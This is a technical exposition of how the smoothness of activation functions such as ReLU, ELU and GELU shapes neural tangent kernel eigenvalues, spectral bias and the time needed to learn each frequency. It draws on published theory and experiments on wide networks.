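# How the smoothness of activation functions shapes what neural networks learn and how fast

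## How a kernel's eigenvalues decide what a network learns first

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to the sum. Engineers choose this function before training, and training adjusts only the weights. Without it, a network of any depth could compute only linear functions of its input. Earlier networks mostly used the S-shaped tanh. ReLU, max(0, x), which has a sharp corner at zero, was then the standard choice for years, and many current networks use smooth variants of it such as GELU and SiLU.

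In one theory of very wide neural networks, the smoothness of the activation function largely determines which patterns a network learns early and how long it takes to learn the rest. Even a corner at a single point can matter. The theory replaces the network with a kernel, a function of two inputs that measures how strongly a correction at one input changes the output at the other. The kernel's eigenvalues determine how fast the network learns each pattern. Smoothness is not the only thing that affects the eigenvalues, and how well the theory describes the networks people actually train is a separate question.

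### The ladder of smoothness

The simplest useful case is a network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Here x is the input, φ the activation function and m the number of hidden units (the width). Unit j has input weights wⱼ, a bias bⱼ and an output weight aⱼ. The weights start random. The sum wⱼ·x + bⱼ is the unit's pre-activation, and the factor 1/√m keeps the output from growing with the width.

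Holzmüller and Schölpple (2026), in *Beyond ReLU*, grade activation functions by a smoothness order s, the order of the lowest derivative that jumps at zero. (They allow a rough spot only at zero, which covers nearly everything in common use.)

| Activation function | Formula | What jumps at zero | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 below zero, 1 above | the value itself | 0 |
| ReLU | max(0, x) | the slope, from 0 to 1 | 1 |
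| ELU with α ≠ 1 | α(e^x − 1) below zero, x above | the slope, from α to 1 | 1 |
| CELU, and ELU with α = 1 | α(e^(x/α) − 1) below zero, x above | the second derivative, from 1/α to 0 | 2 |
| Rectified power | max(0, x)^m | the m-th derivative | m |
| tanh | (e^x − e^−x)/(e^x + e^−x) | nothing | ∞ |
| SiLU | x/(1 + e^−x) | nothing | ∞ |
| GELU | x times the normal cumulative distribution at x | nothing | ∞ |

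ELU is easy to misclassify because its smoothness depends on the parameter α. The curve looks smooth on a plot, but its slope jumps at zero unless α is exactly 1. CELU also divides by α inside the exponent, which makes the slope continuous at zero for every α.

An infinitely differentiable function may not equal its own Taylor series. One example is the function that equals exp(−1/x) for positive x and 0 elsewhere. All its derivatives at zero vanish, so its Taylor series there is zero, but the function is positive for every positive x. Functions that match their Taylor series near every point form a stricter class, the analytic functions, which includes tanh, SiLU and GELU. Polynomials are a stricter class still, since their Taylor series have finitely many terms. A network of fixed depth with a polynomial activation function is therefore limited to producing polynomials up to a fixed degree.

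Fourier analysis breaks a function into waves of different frequencies k, and the smoother the function, the faster the heights of those waves shrink as k grows. If the derivative of order s has a jump, the heights shrink roughly as k^−(s+1), which gives 1/k for a step and 1/k² for a kink. If no derivative has a jump, they shrink faster than every power of k. *Spectral methods* (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026) uses this link between smoothness and wave heights as its working definition of a simple model. However, the link applies to a single fixed function, and a trained network adds up thousands of them with weights adjusted by training. Extending the analysis to the whole network requires a kernel.

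### From gradients to a kernel

Take n training points xᵢ with targets yᵢ, and write rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ for the error at point i. Gradient descent moves every parameter θ a little way down the slope of the squared loss ½Σᵢrᵢ². With very small steps and learning rate η this reads

dθ/dt = −η Σᵢ rᵢ · ∂f(xᵢ)/∂θ

As the parameters move, the output at any input x moves too. By the chain rule,

df(x)/dt = −η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) rᵢ, where K(x, x′) = Σ over all θ of ∂f(x)/∂θ · ∂f(x′)/∂θ

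K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). Its value for a pair of inputs is large when the same parameters influence the output at both.

At the training points themselves the equation becomes dr/dt = −ηKr, with K now an n-by-n matrix. This is exact for small steps, and also not much use yet, because K depends on the parameters and so changes as they do. What Jacot and colleagues proved is that in the limit of infinite width the trouble disappears. The kernel no longer depends on the random draw of the initial weights, and it stays constant throughout training. Now pick an eigenvector v of K, a pattern of errors that K merely rescales: Kv = λv. The component c of the error along v obeys dc/dt = −ηλc, which has the solution

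c(t) = c(0) · exp(−η λ t)

Each component of the error therefore shrinks independently, at a rate set by its eigenvalue λ. Shrinking to 5% of its starting size takes a time of ln 20/(ηλ), or about 3/(ηλ), whatever that size was, so halving the eigenvalue doubles the time.

This setting is the kernel regime. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) describes it another way: a very wide network trains like its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial parameters, which is a linear model in fixed features.

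The theorem that the kernel stays constant assumes an activation function with a bounded second derivative. This rules out ReLU, although all the experiments in the same paper use it. Jacot and colleagues remark that the assumption simplifies the proofs and does not seem strictly necessary.

A second kernel describes the network before training. At infinite width, a network with random weights is a Gaussian random function, and the covariance between its outputs at two inputs is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. Up to constants, this kernel is the average of φ(u)φ(v), where u and v are the random pre-activations at the two inputs. Adding a layer to the network multiplies its NTK by the average of φ′(u)φ′(v) and then adds the deeper network's NNGP kernel. The product accounts for learning in the lower layers, and the added term accounts for learning in the last one. Because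 the NTK depends on the slope φ′, it is one derivative rougher than the NNGP kernel. The step function has no usable slope at its jump, so it has an NNGP kernel but no NTK.

### Patterns as frequencies

When the inputs are spread evenly around a circle, the kernel's eigenfunctions are the waves cos kθ and sin kθ. Gaussian initial weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs. Applying it to a function therefore blurs the function with the same profile at every point. Blurring a sine wave this way changes only its height, so each wave is an eigenfunction, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the blur scales its height.

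On a sphere S^d, the surface of a ball in d+1 dimensions, spherical harmonics replace sine waves, and their degree k replaces frequency. Degree 0 is constant, degree 1 is positive on one hemisphere and negative on the other, and higher degrees divide the surface into finer patches. Holzmüller and Schölpple point out that all such rotation-symmetric kernels have the same eigenfunctions. So when inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere, the activation function can affect the kernel only through its eigenvalues λₖ.

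Basri, Jacobs and colleagues tested this prediction in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019). They calculated that for a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with inputs on the circle, the eigenvalues fall as 1/k² at frequency k, so the learning time should grow as k². They then trained networks on single-frequency targets and recorded when the fitting error reached 5%. With one hidden layer, the measured time grew as k^2.15 without biases (even frequencies only) and as k^1.94 with them. It grew as k^1.94 for a network with five hidden layers and as k^2.11 for a residual network with ten.

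This agreement is better than the theory guarantees. The theorem behind the prediction requires a width that grows as the seventh power of the number of training points. For the 1,001 points here, that factor alone is about 10²¹, while the shallow networks had 4,000 units. But the task, learning a pure wave on a circle, was about as easy as tasks get. In a looser demonstration, Basri and colleagues trained a network on a sum of two waves with frequencies 4 and 14. The network learned the slow wave after 50 epochs (passes through the data) and the whole curve only after about 22,000. The k² law would give a ratio of about 12 rather than 440, so this demonstration illustrates the order of learning better than its rate.

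### The first observations

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, coined the term spectral bias for the tendency of networks to fit low frequencies first, before this tendency had been explained. Their paper appeared in the same month as the one on the NTK and does not use the NTK.

In their main experiment, Rahaman and colleagues trained a ReLU network to reproduce a curve on the interval from 0 to 1. The curve was the sum of ten sine waves with random phases and frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. The network had six layers of 256 units and trained on 200 evenly spaced points for 80,000 steps, using all the points at each step to avoid noise from small batches. Every 100 steps, they took the Fourier transform of the network's output to measure what fraction of each wave it had learned, and they averaged the results over ten runs with new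 random phases. In one version all the waves had equal amplitude, and in the other the amplitude rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest. In both versions, the network learned the low frequencies first.

The second version matters most to the argument because the fast waves were the largest part of the target, yet the network did not learn them first. The exponential law accounts for this, since the fraction of a wave still missing is exp(−ηλt) whatever the wave's height. But the experiment is not a clean test of the law, because a network of this depth and width lies outside the limit in which the law is exact, and the optimizer was Adam, which rescales each parameter's steps.

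The same paper reports two further experiments. In the first, the network learned to classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) from labels contaminated by a wave. Low-frequency contamination hurt performance on held-out digits, but high-frequency contamination hardly affected the best score, because the network fit the true labels before it fit the noise. In the second, the inputs lay on a flower-shaped curve in the plane, and the spectral bias weakened as the number of petals increased. What counts as a high frequency depends on where the data lie, because a signal that oscillates quickly along a winding curve can vary slowly across the plane.

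Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, reported the same ordering with a smooth activation function. They fitted sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x with a tanh network of one hidden layer and 8,000 units, and the network learned the three waves in order of frequency, lowest first. For images, where a full Fourier transform is impractical, they blurred the labels by averaging over nearby images and treated the blurred part as low frequency and the remainder as high. The low part converged faster in a tanh network on MNIST and in two convolutional networks on CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs. So the ordering does not depend on whether the activation function has a kink. Not all iterative methods share it, either. The Jacobi method, an iterative scheme for solving equations, removed the high frequencies first when Xu and colleagues ran it on a Poisson equation.

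Their explanation does involve smoothness. They proved that in a tanh network with one hidden layer, the lower of any two frequencies not yet learned has the larger gradient for nearly all sufficiently small weights. Among weight vectors within distance δ of zero, the fraction of exceptions is at most C·exp(−c/δ). *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extended the approach to general networks, where the network's smoothness determines how the loss falls off with frequency. Because the tanh result requires small weights, it depends on the size of the pre-activations as well as the shape of the activation function.

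*On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a general definition of spectral bias for data with no natural notion of frequency. When the remaining error is expanded in the eigenfunctions of a suitable operator, ordered from slowly to rapidly varying, spectral bias means that the early coefficients shrink sooner than the late ones.

### How long, and how many

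A network learns low frequencies first whenever the kernel's eigenvalues fall with frequency k. How steeply they fall determines whether this is a mild preference or a practical barrier. If they fall as k⁻², frequency 10 takes 100 times as long to learn as frequency 1, and frequency 20 takes 400 times as long. If they fall as e⁻ᵏ, frequency 10 takes e⁹, or about 8,100, times as long as frequency 1, and frequency 20 takes roughly 180 million times as long.

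Exponential decay slows learning more than a power law only at high enough frequencies. If the eigenvalues fall as e^(−0.1k), frequency 10 takes just 2.5 times as long to learn as frequency 1. That is a much smaller slowdown than under the power law, which becomes the faster of the two only at about frequency 92. A target with nothing above frequency 50 would therefore not show exponential decay to be slower. Smoothness determines the type of decay, but the constant in the exponent depends on other things, including the pre-activation scale.

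The same eigenvalues limit how many patterns a model can use when data are noisy. Kernel ridge regression, the standard way to fit with a kernel, adds a penalty of strength γ on complicated functions. The effect is to keep a fraction λ/(λ + γ) of each pattern: almost all of it where λ is well above γ, almost none where λ is well below. Adding up these fractions gives the effective dimension, which *Kernel regression, minimax rates and effective dimensionality* (2016) defines as

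N(γ) = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ)

The effective dimension is a soft count of usable patterns. With a penalty of γ = 10⁻⁶ and eigenvalues λᵢ = i⁻², each term equals 1/(1 + (i/1000)²), which stays near 1 until i approaches 1,000 and then falls slowly. The sum is close to 1000·π/2, or about 1,570. With λᵢ = e⁻ⁱ, each term is 1/(1 + 10⁻⁶eⁱ), which drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around i = 13.8, and the sum is about 13. If the penalty is 100 times weaker, the sum for λᵢ = i⁻² rises tenfold to about 15,700, while the sum for λᵢ = e⁻ⁱ rises only to about 18. *Sharp analysis of low-rank kernel matrix approximations* (2012) gives the general rule that eigenvalues i^(−2β) produce an effective dimension of order γ^(−1/(2β)), and exponentially decaying eigenvalues produce one of order log(1/γ).

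Stopping training early has much the same effect as a regularization penalty. After time t with learning rate η, the network has fitted a fraction 1 − exp(−ηλt) of a pattern with eigenvalue λ, so it has learned roughly the patterns with λ above 1/(ηt). The number of learned patterns grows as the square root of training time if the i-th eigenvalue is i⁻², but only as the logarithm if it is e⁻ⁱ.

In these formulas, i counts individual patterns, but k counts degrees, and on a sphere each degree holds many patterns. Suppose the eigenvalue at degree k were e⁻ᵏ. The patterns with eigenvalues above 10⁻⁶ would be those of degree 0 to 13. There are 27 of them on a circle, 196 on an ordinary sphere, and about 790,000 on the sphere in ten dimensions. *Infinite-Dimensional Spherical Kernel ridge Regression* (2026) proves a matching bound. Eigenvalues that fall as exp(−α·i^(1/q)) give an effective dimension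 of order at most (log(1/γ))^q, and on S^d exponential decay in the degree corresponds to q = d. A steep spectrum is therefore much less restrictive in high dimension than the one-dimensional example suggests. *Kernel regression, minimax rates and effective dimensionality* finds no strong reason to expect spectra from complex data to follow a regular law, and allows for plateaus and changes of slope.

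Effective rank, which is different from effective dimension, is the sum of a kernel matrix's eigenvalues divided by the largest one. It indicates how many eigenvalues are comparable to the largest. The two sequences above have effective ranks of 1.64 and 1.58, even though their effective dimensions differ by a factor of more than 100. Their effective ranks are close because the largest few eigenvalues dominate the sum. A low effective rank alone therefore does not show how much fine detail a network can learn.

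### From the activation function to the eigenvalues

What remains is to compute the eigenvalues from φ. The convenient tool is the Hermite polynomials, a sequence h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on (1, z, (z² − 1)/√2, ...) that are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution, much as sine waves are orthogonal on a circle. Any reasonable activation function is a sum of them,

φ(z) = Σₖ cₖ hₖ(z), with cₖ = the average of φ(Z)hₖ(Z) over a standard normal Z

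and the numbers cₖ are its Hermite coefficients. For the kernel one needs the average of φ(u)φ(v), where u and v are pre-activations at two inputs. Put the inputs on the unit sphere and scale the weights so that pre-activations have variance 1. Then u and v are standard normal variables with correlation ρ = x·x′, leaving biases aside. Hermite polynomials have a special property for such pairs: the average of hⱼ(u)hₖ(v) is ρᵏ when j = k and zero otherwise. All the cross terms drop out, and

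average of φ(u)φ(v) = Σₖ cₖ² ρᵏ

The squared Hermite coefficients are the power-series coefficients of the NNGP kernel. For the NTK the slope enters too. Differentiating φ turns its coefficients into √(k+1)·cₖ₊₁, and multiplying the average of φ′(u)φ′(v) by ρ gives Σₖ k cₖ² ρᵏ. The sum of the two parts is

NTK = Σₖ (1 + k) cₖ² ρᵏ

*Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion* (Murray, Jin and colleagues, 2023) derives this with biases included and extends it to deep networks. The factor 1 + k accounts for the NTK's extra roughness because it gives more weight to the higher terms.

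For ReLU, the squared coefficients begin 0.159, 0.25 and 0.080, and multiplying them by 1 + k gives 0.159, 0.5 and 0.239. The normalization that Murray and colleagues use adds a bias contribution of 0.5 to the constant term, which brings it to 0.659 out of a total of 1.5, or 44%. The effective rank is at most the inverse of that share, about 2.3, for any number of training points. For tanh the bound is 2.4. ReLU and tanh are therefore nearly indistinguishable at the top of the spectrum, even though ReLU has a kink and tanh is analytic. They differ in the tail, where the coefficients fall as a power of k for ReLU and much faster for tanh.

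The tail also determines the eigenvalues at high frequencies. On the circle, ρ = cos θ, and cosᵖθ expands into waves with frequencies no higher than p and the same parity as p. The eigenvalue at frequency k therefore depends only on terms with p ≥ k. A similar formula holds on higher-dimensional spheres. If the Hermite coefficients decay quickly, the high-frequency eigenvalues are very small. For a network with one hidden layer and a polynomial activation function of degree m, the eigenvalues beyond degree m are exactly zero.

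The analysis so far assumes pre-activations with variance 1. If their standard deviation is σ instead, the function to expand is φ(σz), which has different coefficients. For small σ, tanh(σz) is almost a straight line, so c₁ is much larger than the other coefficients. For large σ, it approaches a step function, and its coefficients fall slowly at first and quickly only much later. Its smoothness order is ∞ for every σ. Two networks with the same activation function can therefore have quite different eigenvalues at every frequency that matters in practice.

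### Where the kernel regime stops

The exponential law is exact only at infinite width, but Lee and colleagues found that real networks of practical size closely matched their linearized versions across several architectures and optimizers. Jacot and colleagues examined the kernel in ReLU networks of depth four. After 200 training steps, it had visibly grown at width 500 but had hardly changed at width 10,000. Growth by a common factor acts like a higher learning rate, which may explain why their narrower networks converged faster than theory predicted. Such growth alone would not change the ratios between learning times.

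A change in the kernel's shape is more serious because it also changes the eigenfunctions, so a pattern that was slow to learn at the start can become fast. This happens in feature learning, when the hidden units adapt to the data instead of staying close to their random starting points. The kernel regime excludes feature learning by construction. According to Holzmüller and Schölpple, networks with biases and an activation function of finite order s ≥ 1 have the same power-law decay at every depth, so within the regime a deep network can represent essentially the same functions as a shallow one. Depth helps in practice, which suggests that the omission matters. Basri and colleagues, whose k² prediction held up well, also left open whether such results apply to large real-world systems. Trained language and image models do learn features, and for them the eigenvalues at initialization describe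 the early part of training at best.

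## ReLU and other activations with a kink

ReLU's corner at zero determines how fast the NTK's eigenvalues decay at high frequencies. On the sphere S^d, an activation function of finite smoothness order s ≥ 1 gives eigenvalues that fall with frequency k as k^−(d+2s−1). ReLU has s = 1, so its eigenvalues fall as k^−(d+1).

### From a kink to a power law

The calculation is easiest for the step function. Take two inputs on the sphere at an angle θ to each other, and a unit with random weights and no bias. The unit outputs 1 on one side of a random plane through the center and 0 on the other. The plane passes between the two inputs with probability θ/π. When it does not, both outputs are 1 half of the time and 0 the other half. The average product of the two outputs, which is the NNGP kernel, is therefore

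½(1 − θ/π) = 1/2 − θ/(2π)

This function has a sharp peak where the two inputs coincide. For nearby inputs with correlation ρ = cos θ, the angle θ between them is about √(2(1−ρ)), so the peak comes from a term proportional to (1−ρ)^(1/2). Holzmüller and Schölpple compare a wide random network of step units to a random walk. Between one input and another, the network's output makes many small jumps of random sign, and the variance of their sum grows in proportion to the distance, as in Brownian motion.

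Smoother activation functions follow by integration. The NNGP kernel of φ is the power series Σₖ cₖ²ρᵏ, where the cₖ are the Hermite coefficients. Differentiating it term by term gives exactly the series for the kernel of φ′. Going from φ′ to φ therefore integrates the kernel once in ρ. ReLU is the integral of the step function, and integrating the expression above gives, near ρ = 1,

1/2 − (1−ρ)/2 + (√2/3π)·(1−ρ)^(3/2) + smaller terms

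Each further order of smoothness adds one integration, which raises the fractional power by one. Suppose the s-th derivative of φ jumps by J at zero. That derivative is J times a step function plus a continuous remainder, so after s integrations the kernel contains a term proportional to J²(1−ρ)^(s+1/2). Most of Holzmüller and Schölpple's proof is spent showing that the remainder and its products with the step function contribute no rougher terms.

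The fractional power supplies the entire tail, because the whole powers of 1−ρ are polynomials in ρ and contribute nothing at high frequencies.

A rough argument gives the size of that tail. The eigenvalue at degree k is the factor by which the kernel scales a pattern that changes sign over distances of about 1/k. Over most of the sphere the kernel varies slowly, so the positive and negative parts of the pattern cancel. The remainder comes from a neighborhood of radius 1/k around the point where the inputs coincide, which has volume of order k^−d. Since 1−ρ is about θ²/2, the term (1−ρ)^(s+1/2) has size θ^(2s+1) there, or k^−(2s+1). Multiplying this by the volume gives an eigenvalue of order k^−(d+2s+1).

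Bietti and Bach (2020) turned this kind of estimate into a theorem in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*. If a kernel is a polynomial plus a multiple of (1−ρ)^ν near ρ = 1, with ν not a whole number, its eigenvalues on S^d fall as k^−(d+2ν). (They write the sphere as S^(d−1), so their formula has d − 1 where this one has d.) The coefficients of the kernel's power series fall as p^−(ν+1) in any dimension.

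Besides the NNGP kernel, the NTK contains the kernel of φ′ multiplied by ρ. Since φ′ has smoothness order s−1, its kernel has the fractional power (1−ρ)^(s−1/2). This power is rougher than the NNGP kernel's, so it dominates at high frequencies. Setting ν = s−1/2 gives the decay rate k^−(d+2s−1).

*On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (Bietti and Mairal, 2019) separates the contributions of the two layers in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The gradients of the first-layer weights produce the k^−(d+1) tail, while those of the output weights produce only k^−(d+3). The network therefore learns fine detail almost entirely through its first layer. Bietti and Mairal also found that the functions the ReLU NTK can fit with a penalty of 1 include some with arbitrarily steep slopes. Training only the output weights gives a kernel without this instability, but it learns fine detail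 more slowly.

### The theorem for every finite order

The general result of Holzmüller and Schölpple identifies these function spaces. A function belongs to a kernel's space if the sum of its squared coefficients, each divided by the matching eigenvalue, is finite. On the sphere, eigenvalues that fall as k^−2r give the Sobolev space H^r, the functions whose derivatives up to order r are square-integrable. For 1 ≤ s < ∞ the theorem gives

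NTK: H^(d/2+s−1/2), with eigenvalues of order k^−(d+2s−1)

NNGP: H^(d/2+s+1/2), with eigenvalues of order k^−(d+2s+1)

The NTK result holds for any network with biases, and the NNGP result for any network whose biases start at random values. Without biases, both still hold if the network has at least two hidden layers and φ is neither even nor odd. The results also require that the derivatives of φ grow no faster than a polynomial away from zero. Numerically computed eigenvalues on S² fell at the predicted rates.

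The table gives the exponent of the NTK's decay, first with biases and then for the exceptional case of one hidden layer without them.

| Activation function | s | With biases | No biases, even degrees | No biases, odd degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, LeakyReLU | 1 | d+1 | d+1 | zero from degree 3 |
| SELU, ELU with α ≠ 1 | 1 | d+1 | d+1 | d+3 |
| CELU, ELU with α = 1 | 2 | d+3 | d+5 | d+3 |
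| max(0, x)², squared ReLU | 2 | d+3 | zero from degree 4 | d+3 |

LeakyReLU replaces ReLU's flat half with a gently sloping line, and SELU is a rescaled ELU whose slope still jumps at zero.

The last two columns differ because any activation function is the sum of an even and an odd function, and a network with one hidden layer and no biases splits the same way. ReLU is the sum of an even part, |x|/2, and an odd part, x/2. The odd part is a straight line, so it can produce only linear functions, and the network cannot represent any odd pattern above degree 1. For other activations, a jump in the first, third or fifth derivative belongs to the even part of φ, and a jump in the second or fourth belongs to the odd part. ELU with α ≠ 1 has a jump in its slope, so its even part is rougher than its odd part, whose first jump is in the second derivative. CELU's first jump is in the second derivative,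 so its odd part is rougher.

The same effect appears in the kernel, which has a second fractional power at ρ = −1, where the two inputs point in opposite directions. The contributions from ρ = 1 and ρ = −1 add for one parity and cancel for the other. Biases change the kernel at ρ = −1, which breaks the cancellation.

Before this theorem, most known results concerned ReLU. Bietti and Mairal had derived the eigenvalues for one hidden layer without biases, and Basri and colleagues had done so with biases. Bietti and Bach extended the analysis to deep ReLU networks. *Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Vakili, Bromberg and colleagues, 2021) covered the powers of ReLU, max(0, x)^m. Squared ReLU is smoother than ReLU at zero but also grows much faster away from it, so these results left unclear which difference makes its eigenvalues fall at a different rate. CELU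 grows no faster than ReLU, yet its eigenvalues fall at the same rate as those of squared ReLU, so the behavior at zero determines the exponent.

Holzmüller and Schölpple conjecture that a kink somewhere other than zero has a similar effect. They also conjecture that the roughest activation function sets the rate in a network that mixes several.

For the same exponent, the power law can begin at a higher frequency when the jump J is small, because the fractional term is proportional to J². ELU with α = 0.9 has a jump of only 0.1 in its slope, and on the circle its k^−2 tail is a hundred times smaller than ReLU's. Its second derivative jumps by 0.9, which adds a k^−4 term that is larger than the k^−2 term up to roughly frequency 14. Below that frequency, this ELU behaves like a function of order 2, even though the theorem puts it in the same class as ReLU.

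### The ReLU kernel is nearly the Laplace kernel

The Laplace kernel, exp(−c‖x−x′‖), was a standard tool of machine learning long before the NTK. On the unit sphere, the distance ‖x−x′‖ equals √(2(1−ρ)), so near ρ = 1 the kernel is approximately 1 − c√2·(1−ρ)^(1/2). The ReLU NTK has the same fractional power, so the eigenvalues of the two kernels decay at the same rate.

Geifman, Yadav and colleagues (2020), in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, proved that on the sphere, the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network with one hidden layer and biases has the same function space as the Laplace kernel. For a six-layer ReLU network, they measured eigenvalue decay exponents of 1.94 on the circle and 2.75 on S², close to the theoretical values of 2 and 3. The Laplace kernel gave the same measured values. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace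 Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, then proved that the function spaces are the same for ReLU networks of every depth. They treated both kernels as functions of a complex variable ρ and used the singularities at ρ = 1 and ρ = −1 to show that the p-th power-series coefficient decays as p^−3/2.

The comparison explains why, in earlier experiments, neural networks and the Laplace kernel needed similar numbers of training steps to fit randomly mislabeled data, while the Gaussian kernel, exp(−c‖x−x′‖²), needed far more. The Gaussian kernel has no fractional power at ρ = 1, and its eigenvalues fall exponentially. Random labels vary from point to point, so fitting them requires the high frequencies that the Gaussian kernel learns most slowly.

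The Laplace kernel is the ν = 1/2 case of the Matérn family, a set of kernels from spatial statistics with an adjustable smoothness ν. The NTK of an activation function of order s has the same function space as the Matérn kernel with ν = s − 1/2, so CELU corresponds to ν = 3/2. Vakili and colleagues established this match for powers of ReLU, and Holzmüller and Schölpple's theorem extends it to every finite s.

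Two kernels with the same function space can still have eigenvalues that differ by constant factors. Geifman and colleagues note that this is true of the NTK and the Laplace kernel, even after shifting and rescaling. In their experiments on real data, the difference had little effect on accuracy. A kernel that replaces the distance in the Laplace kernel's exponent with an adjustable power of that distance did slightly better than the NTK. Chen and Xu proved that lowering this power, which makes the kernel rougher, enlarges the function space.

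### How long each frequency takes

Learning time is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue, so a ReLU network on S^d should need a time of order k^(d+1) to learn a pattern of degree k. Basri and colleagues tested this on the circle (d = 1), where the time grew roughly as k², and on S² with single spherical harmonics, where the theory predicts k³. On S², a network with one hidden layer of 16,000 units, trained on 1,001 points, took a time that grew as k^2.74 without biases (even degrees only) and k^2.87 with them. For a residual network with ten hidden layers of 256 units, and the sphere placed at a random orientation in a 30-dimensional input space, the time grew as k^3.13. On the circle, replacing the squared loss with the cross-entropy loss for a two-class problem gave k^2.34, although the theory does not cover cross-entropy.

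In training, too, gradient descent without biases had made no significant progress on odd frequencies from 3 upward when Basri and colleagues stopped it, after 1,800 iterations on the circle and 40,000 on S². They could force a fit by fixing the first layer of a 2,000-unit network and solving for output weights that matched 51 samples of cos 3θ. The resulting function passed through every sample but swung wildly between them, because it consisted entirely of even frequencies whose sum matched cos 3θ at those points.

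For the circle, Basri and colleagues also derived the exact eigenvalues of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with biases, in which only the hidden layer trains:

| Frequency k | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/(2π²) + 1/8 |
| 1 | 1/π² + 1/8 |
| even, 2 or more | (k²+1)/(π²(k²−1)²) |
| odd, 3 or more | 1/(π²k²) |

The extra 1/8 at frequencies 0 and 1 comes from the polynomial part of the kernel. It speeds up learning at these two frequencies, which the power law doesn't account for. As a result, frequency 3 takes 20 times as long to learn as frequency 1, rather than the 9 times given by the power law, and frequency 10 takes 217 times as long, rather than 100.

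The next table shows how much longer the network takes to learn frequency 10 than frequency 1. Two columns use the power law, which gives a ratio of 10^(d+2s−1). The last column uses the exact eigenvalues of the same ReLU network with biases.

| Dimension d | Power law, s = 1 | Power law, s = 2 | ReLU, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 217 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 100,000 | about 1,010 |
| 10 | 10¹¹ | 10¹³ | about 1.1 million |

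The power law is fairly accurate in one and two dimensions. In ten dimensions, it overstates the slowdown at degree 10 on S^10 by a factor of about 90,000, because it holds only for degrees well above the dimension. At lower degrees, the first few terms of the kernel's power series still matter, and they depend on the whole shape of the activation function.

The table also separates the effect of smoothness from that of dimension. At frequency 10, the power law changes the result by a factor of 100 between s = 1 and s = 2 in every dimension, and by a factor of a billion between one dimension and ten for either kind of activation function. Smoothness contributes most of the exponent only when the data have few dimensions.

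### When the data are uneven

All of these results assume inputs spread uniformly over the sphere. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, worked out what happens on a circle divided into regions of different density. The kink makes the problem solvable. Near its peak the ReLU NTK looks like −|θ|/(2π), and the second derivative of that function is a spike at zero. Differentiating the eigenvalue equation twice therefore removes the integral and leaves

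f″(x) = −p(x)/(πλ) · f(x)

where p is the density of the data, f an eigenfunction and λ its eigenvalue. (The full kernel takes six derivatives and some extra algebra to reach the same equation.) Where p is constant, the solution is a wave whose frequency ω satisfies ω² = p/(πλ). A single eigenfunction thus oscillates faster where the data are dense, in proportion to the square root of the density. Solving for the eigenvalue gives λ = p/(πω²), so a wave of frequency k takes a time proportional to k²/p. Their theorem states that the time to learn such a wave on the entire circle is at most of order k²/p*, up to logarithmic factors, where p* is the lowest density anywhere.

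They tested this on a circle with three regions whose densities were in the ratio 1:2:4. The learning speeds in those regions had median ratios of 1:1.96:3.89. For S², they conjectured, without proof, that learning time grows as k³/p. With density ratios of 2, 3 and 4 between the two hemispheres, they measured speed ratios of 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99. Learning time grew roughly as the cube of k, but density had a weaker effect than conjectured, which they attribute to the experiment being sensitive to how the points were sampled.

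Early stopping is harder when the data are unevenly spread. Suppose the signal is a low-frequency wave and the noise a high-frequency one. By the time the network has learned the signal where data are sparse, it may already have fitted the noise where data are dense, in which case no single stopping time suits both regions.

*Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) points out that real datasets are usually highly clustered, while earlier theory covered only uniform and piecewise constant densities. However, a theory published a year earlier covered much more general densities, though only for the exponent.

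### From eigenvalues to the loss curve

Velikanov and Yarotsky (2021), in *Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks*, left the sphere altogether. Their inputs fill an ordinary d-dimensional space with any smooth density that falls off fast enough, and their activation functions are the powers max(0, z)^q. The NTK then contains a term proportional to |x−x′|^(2q−1), the flat-space version of the fractional power. A general theorem about such kernels from 1970 gives the n-th largest eigenvalue as

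λₙ ≈ Λ · n^−(1+(2q−1)/d)

The density affects the constant Λ but not the exponent. The exponent also holds for fractional q, except for half-integers (1/2, 3/2 and so on), where 2q−1 is even and the term becomes smooth.

For whole-number q, this is the rate on the sphere, counted by individual pattern n instead of by degree k. On S^d, the number of patterns up to degree k grows as k^d, so n is of order k^d. Substituting k = n^(1/d) into k^−(d+2s−1) gives n^−(1+(2s−1)/d), which is Velikanov and Yarotsky's formula with q = s. Their d is therefore the same as the d in S^d, the number of directions in which the data can vary, not the d+1 coordinates of the surrounding space. The dimensions match because a bias acts like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. A network with biases therefore treats points in d dimensions as directions in d+1 dimensions, and those directions form part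 of S^d. Papers that write the sphere as S^(d−1) give the ReLU rate as k^−d, which is the same result.

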